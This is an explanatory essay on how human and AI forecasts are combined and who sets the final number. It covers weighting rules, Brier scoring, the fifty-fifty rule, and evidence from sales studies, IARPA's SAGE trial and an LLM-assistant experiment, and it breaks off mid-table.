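# Who should have the final word in hybrid human and AI forecasting teams

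## How a hybrid forecast is made and what the final word means

A hybrid forecast is a single probability, or other number, that combines human and AI forecasts on the same question. Intelligence agencies, companies and forecasting platforms have tried such forecasts on wars, elections, interest rates, disease outbreaks and product sales. They combine the two because humans and AI tend to fail on different kinds of questions. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes machine forecasts as strong where historical data are plentiful and weak on rare or idiosyncratic events, where a person's knowledge of the subject can still help. *Predicting the future with humans and AI* (Mellers, Lu and McCoy) hypothesizes that people may resist a hybrid less than they resist an algorithm on its own. The leading AI systems have recently begun to score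 about as well as the best human forecasters.

Suppose a foreign ministry wants to know whether a ceasefire that began this week will still hold in 90 days. Its human team puts the chance at 30%, and an AI system, working separately, puts it at 60%. If both forecasts were given in words, this large difference might not show. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose comments appear in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), points out that experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% chance to an 80% chance and so could describe both forecasts.

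The question needs the same precision, or nobody will be able to tell later whose forecast was closer. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *If a bilateral ceasefire or peace agreement in the Russo-Ukraine conflict* (2025) asked how long a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine would last if one took effect before 2026. The count runs in calendar days from the first day of the truce and ends if either government withdraws, major military operations resume, or the agreement expires without renewal. Minor violations do not end it. Even so, the organisers had to clarify in May 2025 that two parallel unilateral truces would not qualify. Once the outcome is known under such terms, the question is called a resolved question, and forecasts of it can be scored. Without a qualifying ceasefire, the organisers void the question, and it provides no evidence about the forecasters' accuracy.

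The ministry could simply print both numbers. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does something like this: it displays expert forecasts, community forecasts and the output of three AI systems side by side, with no single settled figure. That suits a reader who wants to browse. An official who needs one probability for a briefing or a budget has to get from two numbers to one, and printing both only hands the job to that official. If *w* is the AI's weight, meaning its share in the average, the combined forecast is

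(1 − *w*) × 30% + *w* × 60%.

Giving the 60% forecast a weight of zero produces a combined forecast of 30%, a weight of one produces 60%, and the fifty-fifty rule, which weights both forecasts equally, produces 45%. The team can't work out the right weight from the two forecasts alone.

### Three powers in one phrase

People who want a human to have "the final word" may mean any of three powers. The first is setting the weights, usually before anybody has seen the question. The second, if the team allows it, is changing the number on a single question after both forecasts are in. The third is deciding what to do about the ceasefire, such as whether to send monitors. Strictly speaking, the final word on a forecast is the power to settle the number the team issues, which includes the first two powers but not the third.

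In SAGE, a platform built by Benjamin and colleagues, users controlled their own forecasts, but an algorithm set the weights used to combine them. SAGE competed in a forecasting programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran in 2019. It showed some users a statistical model's prediction and let them give it as much or as little weight as they liked in their own forecasts. The algorithm then pooled all the users' forecasts with the models' forecasts, so a user could overrule the model completely on a question and still move the issued forecast only a little.

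The decision to act is even further removed from the forecast. Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, told the same Harvard Kennedy School panel that she wants prediction tools to take her up to the point of decision, and human judgment and responsibility to take over from there. An official who holds that view can still let a formula set the final forecast.

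In practice, forecasting and deciding are harder to separate. Suppose the ministry has a standing rule to send monitors when the chance of the ceasefire holding is at least 50%. If the human forecast is 30% and the AI forecast is 60%, the combined forecast reaches 50% only if the AI's weight is at least two thirds. If an analyst, months earlier, set that weight at 0.7, the combined forecast is 51% and the monitors go. If the analyst set it at 0.6, the forecast is 48% and they don't. The minister has formally decided in both cases, but unless she checks how the forecast was made, the analyst who chose the weight has made much of the decision.

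### Four ways to settle the number

*PLACO* (2026) divides human–AI methods into deferral, where a model learns when to pass a case to a human expert, and combination, where both contribute to the answer. *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (2025) cites a list of five types, including experts adjusting an algorithm's forecast and statistical corrections to experts' forecasts. Grouping methods by who or what acts last is more useful for deciding who should have the final word, and it gives four arrangements.

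The simplest method is a fixed formula, which people choose in advance and then don't override. The weights may be equal or based on track records. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) estimates them from questions that have already resolved. The procedure is fixed, but the weights can vary from question to question. The best-performing version of SAGE counted a machine forecast as equal to eight average-skill people on questions about a data series and to four on other questions. If twelve people average 30% on the ceasefire question and the machine's forecast is 60%, the machine would hold four shares out of sixteen and the result would be 37.5%, leaving aside SAGE's further adjustments for skill, age of forecast and overconfidence. If fewer people answered with the same average, the machine's share would grow and the result would rise, even though nobody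 had changed their mind. The result would be 45% with four people, when the machine's share is half, and 54% with one.

A second possibility is that a human edits last. This is common in business, where a program produces a baseline and a planner revises it. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, calls such adjustments the most frequent form of judgmental forecasting in practice, and reports that practitioners see them as a way of "owning" predictions that others generated. In a newer version, a person consults a language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, before answering, as participants did in the experiment reported in *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025). For the ceasefire, the team leader would see the 60%, weigh it against a report that one commander is ignoring orders, and issue perhaps 35%, which is an override. She might also issue the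 60% unchanged. If she does so with little thought, she formally has the final word but adds almost nothing to the forecast. A small pilot study of forecasting teams, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), used the label "Automators" for participants who adopted the model's answer with little reasoning of their own.

An AI can also combine the forecasts last, treating the human forecast as one more piece of evidence and issuing the final number. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, an early test, gave the language models GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and collected their revised answers. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) has a language model revise a statistical baseline, as human planners have done, but permits only certain changes and requires evidence for them. Given a human forecast of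 30% and an AI forecast of 60%, a model in this role might read the human team's reasons and return 40%, or it might stay at 60%. This arrangement is harder to inspect than a formula because nobody can see in advance how much weight the model will give each forecast.

Finally, a rule can assign each question to a person or a machine. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) points to a large algorithmic literature on such rules, under names like "learning to defer" and "triage". A simple example is the tree in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026). A human and a machine each answer yes or no without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second human breaks the tie. With 50% as the dividing line, the ministry team's forecast on the ceasefire counts as a no and the AI's as a yes, so the question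 goes to another person. Had the AI's forecast been 45%, both would have counted as a no and nobody else would have been asked. The tree always ends with an answer that at least one human has given independently. But it treats 45% and 5% as the same answer, so an office that needs a probability has to get it some other way.

### Scoring the forecasts

To compare these arrangements, forecasters mostly use the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For one yes-or-no question it is

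(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for a set of questions is the average. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. The ceasefire forecasts come out as follows.

| Forecast that the ceasefire holds | Score if it holds | Score if it collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4900 | 0.0900 |
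| 45% | 0.3025 | 0.2025 |
| 60% | 0.1600 | 0.3600 |

Squaring penalizes large misses heavily and gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true chance of an event is *q*, the expected score of a forecast *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is smallest when the forecaster states exactly *q*, and the second is luck, which no forecaster can remove. Suppose the ceasefire's true chance of lasting 90 days is 40%. The human team's 30% then has an expected score of 0.25 and the AI's 60% has 0.28, so the human team is the better forecaster here. But the ceasefire still has a 40% chance of holding, in which case the AI gets a much better score, so one resolved question is very weak evidence about who should have had the final word.

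Averages over real questions are usually closer together than the numbers in the table. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared its forecasters with prediction market prices on 16 US races. The forecasters averaged 0.086 and the market averaged 0.101, assuming the Democrat would win the undecided race in Alaska. In Iowa, the only race where the two favoured different candidates, the forecasters gave the eventual winner a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%, for scores of 0.23 and 0.32.

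Scores from different publications may not be directly comparable. Benjamin and colleagues add up the squared error over every possible answer, so their scores run from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, their score is double the figure above.

Calibration, a separate property, is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a team is well calibrated, about 30 in every 100 events to which it gives a 30% chance will happen. Even a forecaster who knows very little can be well calibrated. If 40% of all ceasefires last 90 days, someone who gives every ceasefire a 40% chance of lasting that long is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones are more likely to last. Tetlock therefore names a second requirement for good forecasting, called resolution, which is the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. This use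 of the term is unrelated to whether a question has been resolved. The Brier score rewards both calibration and resolution.

### The forecasters, human and machine

A superforecaster is a person selected for a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from Tetlock's research and is a registered trademark of the company Good Judgment. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch writes for Good Judgment that candidates must answer at least 100 questions on its public site to be considered for certification. He also objects to equating superforecasters with the "Pros" of Metaculus, a rival forecasting platform. Pros are also top forecasters, but a different organisation selected them, so a result against Pros does not necessarily apply to superforecasters.

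A bot is an AI system that researches and submits forecasts without human help on the question. Metaculus runs tournaments for bots, and the rules of its *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) begin with "No human in the loop". Metaculus explained in earlier rules that the owner's opinion on a question must not influence the bot, and that the owner may not preview the bot's forecasts on open questions and then adjust the bot. In its competitions for people, Metaculus (2025) lets entrants use AI tools as long as the final submissions reflect "their own decisions and understanding". A bot and a human entrant can therefore use the same language model.

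Machine forecasters have changed, and much of the evidence on hybrids predates the change. In the classic business studies, the machine was a statistical model of a company's own figures; *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes how Blattberg and Hoch (1990) compared such models with experts in five firms. In 2019, SAGE still relied mainly on ARIMA and similar methods, which project a series of numbers from its own past. Only about 45% of its questions had a clearly matching series, and for most of the others the team's tools covered few questions or performed poorly. Today's systems start from the text of the question. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe agents that retrieve evidence, call on other software and revise a forecast over several steps, although they find no proof that language models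 extend a series of numbers better than specialised methods do. The top entry in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent material, collects forecasts from several models and has another model write the final one. In a demonstration in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system from the company FutureSearch used 212 sources to estimate a 7% chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040, which took five minutes and cost $8; a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%.

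ARIMA could not have produced a forecast for the ceasefire question, so the human team would have set the number by default. An AI agent can produce a figure for almost any question that can be put into words. Disagreements like 30% against 60% can now arise across the whole list of questions, including the political ones that people used to forecast alone, and weights that worked for sales figures in 1990 need to be tested again on these questions.

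## The fifty-fifty rule and the evidence for it

The best-known case for weighting human and machine forecasts equally comes from business. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) compared managers with simple statistical models in five forecasting situations, each at a different company. They recommended the equal weighting given in their subtitle, "50% Model + 50% Manager". Under this fifty-fifty rule, neither the manager nor the model has the final word on any single question.

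Most earlier research compared the accuracy of experts and models, and usually found the experts less accurate. The psychologist Paul Meehl reached that conclusion about clinical predictions in 1954. Cox and Summers, in *Heuristics and Biases in the Intuitive Projection of Retail Sales*, found the same among experienced retail buyers. The buyers projected unusually good or bad sales forward without allowing enough for the usual drift back towards the average, and a simple model that did allow for it was more accurate. Blattberg and Hoch asked instead whether a manager's forecast adds anything when the company already has the model's. A manager's forecast can have this complementary value even if it is less accurate than the model's.

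To measure intuition, they split each manager's forecast into the part that the database explains and the remainder, which they counted as intuition. Suppose the database figures for a product would normally lead a manager to forecast sales of 1,000 units, and she forecasts 1,150. Her intuition on that product is +150. A single difference like this could reflect inside knowledge, a hunch or a slip. But if sales tend to beat the model's forecast when her intuition is positive and fall short of it when her intuition is negative, she is using information that the model lacks.

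Blattberg and Hoch measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* reports that models and managers were about equally accurate by this measure. The managers' forecasts explained on average 25% of the variation that the models left unexplained. Combining the two beat either one alone in all five situations. The average gain in R² over the better single input was 0.09, or 16%, which implies that the better input averaged roughly 0.56 and the combination roughly 0.65. These figures are cross-validated, so the test cases were not the ones used to fit the weights. This matters because adding a second input to a regression can never worsen its fit to the data used to fit it, even if the input is useless.

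The gain is smaller than it may sound. On the implied averages, unexplained variation falls from 44% to 35%, which would shrink the typical error by about a tenth. Armstrong and Collopy (1998) point out in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, a review of 47 studies, that Blattberg and Hoch did not estimate the error reduction. R² also doesn't measure bias. A manager who always forecasts 20% too high can still get a perfect R² because the regression removes the excess, but a plain average would leave half of it in the issued forecast.

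Blattberg and Hoch also tested whether equal weights could replace fitted ones, and favoured the even split. Equal weights are practical because a company can use them without the long record of results it would need to estimate weights well. Harvey (2005), in *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts*, also advises forecasters to average the two forecasts rather than use judgment to combine them. Armstrong and Collopy treat equal weights as the benchmark for any other scheme, and cite a field study of revenue forecasting in US state governments, which found that states with a formal procedure for combining forecasts were more accurate than states where officials weighted them by judgment.

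### What the model and the manager each contributed

The model's strength is that it produces the same forecast from the same numbers, whether they represent costs or revenues. Armstrong and Collopy observe that a product manager may take a rise in sales as the start of sustained growth but dismiss an equally large fall as temporary. People also see patterns in random movement. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* reviews an experiment in which MBA and PhD students extrapolated from noise and were slower than a standard smoothing formula to detect real shifts in a series.

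The manager's strength is knowing about circumstances missing from the data. Meehl's example was a model that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. Anybody who knows that the person has just broken a leg can do better than the model, however accurate it usually is. In business, the equivalent might be a supply shortage, a planned promotion or a decision to stop marketing a product. The knowledge has to be specific. Edmundson and colleagues (1988) compared forecasters who knew the product with those who knew only the industry, and found that only product knowledge made forecasts significantly more accurate.

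Franses (2011), in *Averaging model forecasts and expert forecasts*, also splits the expert's forecast into a part that an equation can reproduce and a part that reflects intuition, but he argues that the gain from averaging can come from the reproducible part. An expert with fairly stable habits is in effect a second model, and averaging two different models often helps even if neither has inside information. He reports support for this in 1,221 cases. If he is right, some of the benefit that companies credit to their managers' special knowledge could come from any reasonably good second method that works differently from the first.

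Two older experiments in Armstrong and Collopy's review help to separate these explanations. In the first, people with no knowledge of the subject extended 68 monthly series by eye. Averaging their forecasts with statistical ones cut the percentage error by about 7% compared with the average source alone. Averaging six statistical methods for the same series cut it by 6.1%, so adding people helped only slightly more than adding statistical methods. In the second, security analysts forecast the earnings of 96 firms they followed. Combining analysts with statistical methods reduced error by 5.2%, against 2.1% for combining two statistical methods and 0.6% for combining two sets of analysts. When the people knew something about the firms, mixing human and statistical forecasts therefore helped more than combining forecasts of either kind alone. All these gains are relative to the average source,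 an easier standard than the better source, which Blattberg and Hoch used.

### Bracketing

Two forecasts bracket the truth when one is too low and the other too high. The term comes from *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006). Here are three pairs of forecasts a company might have had for a product that sold 100 units.

| Model | Manager | Average | Model's error | Manager's error | Error of the average |
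|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 120 | 105 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 90 | 150 | 120 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 110 | 130 | 120 | 10 | 30 | 20 |

With forecasts of 90 and 120, the two errors partly cancel and the average beats both sources. With 90 and 150, the forecasts still fall on either side of the truth, but the manager's error is so large that the average is worse than the model's forecast. Even so, the average is better than picking a source at random, which has an expected error of 30. With 110 and 130, both forecasts are too high, so the errors don't cancel and the average does exactly as well as a random pick.

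So when the measure is the size of the error, averaging never does worse than choosing at random, and over a set of forecasts it does better if even one pair brackets the truth. Larrick and Soll found that people often mistakenly believe the average of two estimates is only as accurate as the average judge. Beating the better source is harder. If the errors are *a* and *b* on opposite sides of the truth, with *a* the smaller, the average misses by (*b* − *a*)/2, which is less than *a* only if *b* is less than three times *a*.

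Probabilities work a little differently. A ceasefire either holds (1) or collapses (0), so forecasts of 30% and 60% can never lie on opposite sides of the outcome. Averaging still helps, because the Brier score squares the error. For any two probabilities *p* and *q*,

score of the average = average of the two scores − (*p* − *q*)²/4.

For forecasts of 30% and 60%, the last term is 0.0225. If the ceasefire holds, the average of 45% scores 0.3025, while the two separate forecasts have a mean score of 0.325. Averaging therefore beats a random choice between the human team and the AI. It doesn't beat the AI, which happened to be closer, because the average can never beat the closer forecast on a single yes-or-no question.

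The average can have a better expected score than either forecast if the two forecasts fall on either side of the event's true chance. If the ceasefire's true chance of holding is 40%, the average of 45% has an expected score of 0.2425, better than the human team's 0.25 and the AI's 0.28.

### The test on pharmaceutical sales

The econometricians Philip Hans Franses and Rianne Legerstee tested the rule on a much larger body of business forecasts in *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (2009). An SKU, or stock-keeping unit, is one specific product as a warehouse counts it. The headquarters of a Dutch-based pharmaceutical firm used a statistical package to forecast sales for each of the next twelve months from past sales alone. It sent these forecasts to local experts in 37 countries, who then made their own. The data run from October 2004 to October 2006, with between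 10 and 85 products per country. Some countries had two experts, whom Franses and Legerstee treated as one, for a total of 37.

For each of 444 combinations of expert and forecasting horizon, they tried weights for the model from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one with the smallest error. The expert alone was best in 4.73% of cases, the model alone in 5.86%, and a mixture of the two in 89.41%. The model's best weight, averaged across experts, was between 0.49 and 0.55 at every horizon.

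Franses and Legerstee chose each weight after the sales were known, and the options included using either source alone, so the best mixture could not do worse than either one. The 89% therefore shows that both sources nearly always had something to contribute, but not that a fifty-fifty average would have won that often. The best weights also varied widely between experts. At the one-month horizon, the model's best weight was between 0.4 and 0.6 for only 12 of the 37 experts, and it was zero for two experts and one for two others. Franses and Legerstee recommend equal weights for a manager who knows nothing about the expert, and different weights for a manager who does. At horizons of up to five months, for example, the best mixtures gave the most weight to experts aged around 40, while gender and years in the post made no detectable difference.

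The experts had seen the model's forecast before making their own, so the fifty-fifty rule amounts to accepting half of every change they made to it. If the model's forecast is 1,000 units and the expert raises it to 1,200, the average is 1,100. At the one-month horizon, experts moved the forecast away from actual sales in 36% of cases, and halving the change would have reduced the error they added. In 33% they moved it in the right direction but not far enough, so halving the change would have lost part of a good correction. In another 26% they moved it in the right direction but too far, so the two forecasts bracketed actual sales and their average could be more accurate than either.

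Bracketing also helps explain when the best weights are close to equal. If the truth lies between the two forecasts, and neither source is systematically nearer to it, the truth will be about halfway between them on average. Franses and Legerstee checked this by comparing how often each expert's forecasts bracketed sales with how far that expert's best weight was from 0.5. Their one-month estimates imply a typical distance of about 0.31 for an expert who brackets 20% of the time and about 0.21 for one who brackets 30%. The pattern was clear at horizons of one to five months and at eleven and twelve months, but absent at six to ten. Even at one month, bracketing accounted for only about 14% of the differences between experts, so a firm could not set its weights from bracketing rates alone.

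Equal weights have done reasonably well outside sales too. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) pooled computer models and human forecasts of US Covid-19 cases and deaths, and compared equal weights with weights based on past performance. Performance weights improved the forecasts of deaths when the pool contained only computer models. In the mixed pool, whether they helped or hurt depended on how the researchers filled in missing forecasts. The weights applied to individual contributors rather than to humans and machines as groups, so this did not test the fifty-fifty rule. In *Judgmental Selection of Forecasting Models* (2018), people chose which statistical model to use instead of producing numbers. A simple combination of their choices with an algorithm's again beat either alone.

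### When the machine has read the same news

Equal weights were a sensible default in these studies because the human and the machine were about equally accurate, they had different information, and the human forecast was more than a copy of the machine's. Armstrong and Collopy would add that the human must be free of strong bias, a condition they think companies often ignore. In a survey they cite, 64% of 45 managers at a large conglomerate believed that forecasts were frequently politically motivated.

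The leading AI systems currently score about level with the best human forecasters, so the condition of similar accuracy holds in that important case. It may not hold for an ordinary team of analysts, and it will eventually fail for everyone if the AI keeps improving and the humans don't. It had already failed for some of the pharmaceutical experts in 2004. For one of them, the best weight for the model was 0.9 or higher at all twelve horizons, so an even split would have produced a worse forecast than using the model alone.

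An office has to protect the independence of the human forecast deliberately. Suppose an analyst's own estimate is 120 and the machine's is 100. After seeing the machine's figure, she reports 104. The office averages 104 with 100 and issues 102. It believes it has given her half the weight, but her own view has moved the forecast only a tenth of the way from 100 to 120. Offices may not notice, because it is usually unknown what experts do with a model's forecast, as Legerstee, Franses and Paap (2011) remark in *Do experts incorporate statistical model forecasts and should they?* Scoring people individually can make the problem worse. In *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts*, Franses and Legerstee (2011) found that experts who stayed close to the model tended to have smaller errors. An analyst who wants a good personal score therefore has a reason to stay close, even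 though this leaves her with less to add to an average. To prevent this, the office has to record the human forecast before anyone on the team sees the machine's, and the team has to avoid consulting the same language model while preparing it.

The condition that AI agents have changed most is that the experts and the model use different information. The pharmaceutical firm's package used only past sales, and the experts knew this, so only they could take other facts about the market into account. An agent that searches the web before forecasting can find news of a strike, a new law or a product recall as soon as a newspaper reports it. It may also find market prices and published expert forecasts, in which case its forecast already includes a good deal of human judgment. In 1998, Armstrong and Collopy similarly expected little benefit from adding judgment to a series that was itself the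 product of many unbiased judgments, such as a market price.

A person who edits the AI's forecast is now more likely to double count, or adjust for a fact that the forecast already reflects. For example, the ministry's team leader lowers the AI's 60% because of a report that one commander is ignoring orders. If the AI had already taken that report into account, her adjustment counts it twice. A fifty-fifty average of separate human and AI forecasts avoids this error because each forecast counts the report once, but the human forecast no longer contributes any extra information from the report.

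Humans can still contribute information that no search will find. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* advises managers to look for information "that is not or cannot be digitised". For the ceasefire, that might be a private conversation with a negotiator or a classified report that the AI system is not allowed to read. Teams with such sources still meet the original condition, but teams that forecast from the same newspapers as the AI mostly do not.

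Forecasters who read the same news can still make different mistakes, though. Yaniv et al. (2012) describe an estimate as the truth plus random error plus a constant bias. Averaging reduces the random error even if both forecasters have read the same reports, and it reduces the bias too if they lean in opposite directions. That is probably why the people who knew nothing about the 68 monthly series still improved the statistical forecasts. But an office can reduce random error by running the AI several times or averaging several AI systems, at much less cost than a human team. These grounds justify giving the humans half the weight only if their errors differ enough from the AI's to make their forecast worth more than another AI forecast.

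The average can improve on the better source's Brier score by at most a quarter of the squared gap between the two forecasts, so averaging has less to offer as the human and AI forecasts converge. With forecasts of 30% and 60%, the maximum gain is 0.0225. If reading the same news narrows the gap to ten percentage points, the maximum falls to 0.0025, and an office with good evidence that one source is more accurate will often do better to use that source alone.

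## What hybrid forecasting tournaments and trials found

The studies behind the fifty-fifty rule mostly concerned sales, which a company can check every month. IARPA ran a much larger test, on political and economic events, in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which lasted nearly three years and ended in May 2020. Beger and Ward's (2018) *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* describes a first trial in 2018, in which volunteers, paid online workers and an automated statistical system forecast more than 150 questions. The main results come from a second trial, from April to November 2019. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* reports a 10% improvement over a human-only baseline, though the machines account for only part of that, and possibly a small part.

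### How SAGE produced a forecast

The 2019 trial of SAGE lasted eight months and involved 1,085 people and 398 questions on subjects such as interest rates, battle deaths, flu cases and resignations of national leaders. Of the participants, 547 used SAGE. The other 538 formed the human-only baseline and used a separate platform, run by the competition's testers, that had no charts or machine forecasts. Both groups came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. SAGE users earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts, and could win prizes for accuracy.

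Benjamin and colleagues randomly divided the SAGE users into three groups. The first saw news articles and historical data. The second also saw an ARIMA model's forecast. The third could also adjust that forecast, for instance by choosing a different model or changing the range of data it used, but rarely did. Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 of the 398 questions.

An algorithm then pooled the forecasts. It used only the most recent 40% of the human forecasts on each question and gave newer ones more weight. It also gave more weight to forecasts from people who had good track records, updated often in small steps, or wrote longer explanations with sources and numbers.

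Next, it moved individual forecasts away from 0% and 100% to correct for people's tendency to be overconfident. It then moved the pooled forecast closer to 0% or 100%, because an average of many people's forecasts tends not to be confident enough. Suppose five analysts each know a different reason why a ceasefire should hold, and each puts the chance at 70%. Their average is 70%, but somebody who knew all five reasons would go higher. A common correction raises the odds to a power. With a power of 1.5, 70% becomes 78%. SAGE's best version applied only a light correction of this kind, and Benjamin and colleagues found that this distinguished it from their other ways of pooling human forecasts.

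Finally, the algorithm added the machine forecast, giving it the weight of four or eight average human forecasters. People made about 380 forecasts per question across the two platforms, counting updates, so the machine forecast probably had a small share of the total weight on most questions.

A formula had the final word, but the researchers ran many formulas at once. The published scores compare the best SAGE formula with the best baseline formula, both picked after the outcomes were known. An office has to choose its formula beforehand, so it will probably score somewhat worse than the best SAGE formula did.

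### Where the improvement came from

The best official SAGE formula scored 0.3065, and the best baseline formula scored 0.3398. SAGE's score was 0.0333 lower, which is the 10% advantage that IARPA reports. On SAGE's 0-to-2 scale, spreading the probability evenly would score 0.5 on a question with two possible answers and 0.8 on one with five.

Benjamin and colleagues traced the sources of this advantage by rebuilding the forecast in stages. SAGE's method for pooling human forecasts, applied only to the baseline group, would have produced about 31% of the advantage. Adding the forecasts of SAGE's own users brought the total to about 97%, and adding the machine forecasts directly to the pool supplied the remaining 3%.

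The middle stage is hard to interpret because it added some machine influence and also doubled the number of people. Many SAGE users had seen a model's forecast before making their own. The best SAGE formula pooled the forecasts of both groups, while the baseline used only those of its own 538 users. Some of the hybrid's advantage may therefore come from having more forecasters.

Comparisons within SAGE avoid this problem. On questions where the team's strongest model was available, the pooled forecasts of users who could see a model's forecast had Brier scores 6% better than those of users who could not. Including machine forecasts in the final formula improved the score by another 2 to 3 percentage points. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own.

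Seeing the machine forecast helped skilled users but did not help users on average. Benjamin and colleagues adjusted scores for question difficulty, so that zero is average and lower is better. On questions with charts, skilled forecasters who saw the model scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 in the human-only condition. But across all users and questions, the group that saw the standard model forecast averaged 0.039, slightly worse than the −0.021 for people who had no charts or models.

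One reason is that most users paid the machine little attention. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, modelled each user's forecast as

*α* × own belief + (1 − *α*) × machine forecast.

They could not observe what users believed before seeing the machine forecast, so they estimated it from users who saw only historical data. On average, users gave their own belief a weight (*α*) of 0.86 and the machine forecast a weight of 0.14. With those weights, a user who believed a ceasefire had a 30% chance of holding and then saw a machine forecast of 60% would answer about 34%.

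On 153 questions that Benjamin and colleagues compared, the two main statistical models beat the average human forecast and fell only slightly behind the best pooled forecast from people who had not seen a machine's. Their accuracy did not justify giving them a low weight. According to Abeliuk and colleagues, only the best forecasters trusted the models when the models were likely to do well. Abeliuk told USC Viterbi, the SAGE team's engineering school, that the researchers had expected users to rely on the models too much. Instead, users readily dismissed a model that disagreed with them, even though a model's forecast can add something only when it differs from the user's.

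The machine and the crowd also did well on different questions. The correlation between their scores was only 0.3, so each could make up for some of the other's failures. Benjamin and colleagues looked for features that would show in advance which source to trust on a question, but found no clear pattern. Late in the season, a statistical model trained on the accumulated results could identify bad machine forecasts somewhat better than chance. Assigning each question to a person or a machine requires knowing which to trust, while a weighted average does not, which is a practical argument for combining forecasts when that knowledge is missing.

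Machine forecasts helped most when there were few human forecasters. When Benjamin and colleagues deleted the forecasts of randomly chosen users, the pooled forecast got worse, but less so if it included machine forecasts. They conclude that the main advantage of their hybrid was that it could cover more questions with the same number of people. For a ministry with ten analysts and 400 questions, that could matter more than a 10% better score.

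### Superforecasters against the hybrids

Good Judgment reports a less favourable result for hybrids. On a page preserved in Longterm Wiki's *The Superforecasters Track Record*, the company says that 100 superforecasters beat hybrid systems combining machine learning with forecasts from more than 1,000 people. The description fits the systems in IARPA's competition, but the company's one-line claim doesn't include scores or the name of a competition.

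Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' work. The company writes in *Not So Fast* that it uses AI for tasks from question generation to report writing but always keeps humans involved in client work. But Hatch says it is also building its own AI forecasting tools.

Hatch also says a fair contest between superforecasters and AI would need the same questions, starting time, access to information and scoring rules for both, and enough questions for the result to be meaningful. His company's claim about hybrids should be held to the same standard. A headline can't show whether the comparison met those conditions or by how much the superforecasters won.

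Even if the contest was fair, it compared different groups of people. Superforecasters are a selected few who discuss questions in teams. The hybrids, if they were IARPA's, used online workers whose pay depended mainly on turning up each week. The result would then show that a small group of excellent forecasters can beat a large ordinary crowd with statistical models, which is useful to an office deciding whom to hire. It would not show that the excellent forecasters were better off without the models. Testing that would require another group, in which a formula combined superforecasters' forecasts with the machine's. SAGE's results give some reason to expect that group to do best, since the skilled users in SAGE were the ones who gained from seeing a model.

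### People who consult a language model

SAGE users saw a chart and a number. In November 2023, Schoenegger and colleagues tested a more flexible arrangement, in which participants could discuss a question with a language model before answering. Participants had the final word on each forecast and could copy the model's figure, argue with it or ignore it.

The analysis covered 991 people recruited online. They forecast six numbers about five weeks ahead, including a US share index, migrant arrivals across the Mediterranean and the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. One group had an assistant based on GPT-4-Turbo, then among the strongest models, which was told to follow the habits of superforecasters. Another group had the same model, but told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). Neither assistant could search the internet.

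The control group also had an assistant, an older and weaker model called DaVinci-003 that was instructed not to make forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues wanted everyone to use a chat window so that extra engagement alone would not give the main assistants an advantage. But the trial therefore had no group without AI, and the control assistant differed from the others both because it was weaker and because it did not forecast. As Xu and colleagues point out, the trial does not isolate what caused the improvement.

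Compared with the control group, the sensible assistant reduced people's errors by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant. The overconfident assistant helped as much as the sensible one mostly because of a single question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency. Some participants seem to have confused it with Bitcoin's price, a far smaller number. When the researchers asked the overconfident assistant for its own forecasts, they were too high on all six questions. Such high forecasts would have hurt people on most questions, but helped on this one, where many people were guessing much too low.

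The table shows the errors with and without that question. Errors are measured in units of the spread of the control group's errors on each question, and zero is perfect. The right-hand columns give the error of each group's median forecast, a simple way to combine its members' answers.

| Assistant | Average person, all six questions | Average person, without Bitcoin | Median forecast, all six questions | Median forecast, without Bitcoin |
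|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
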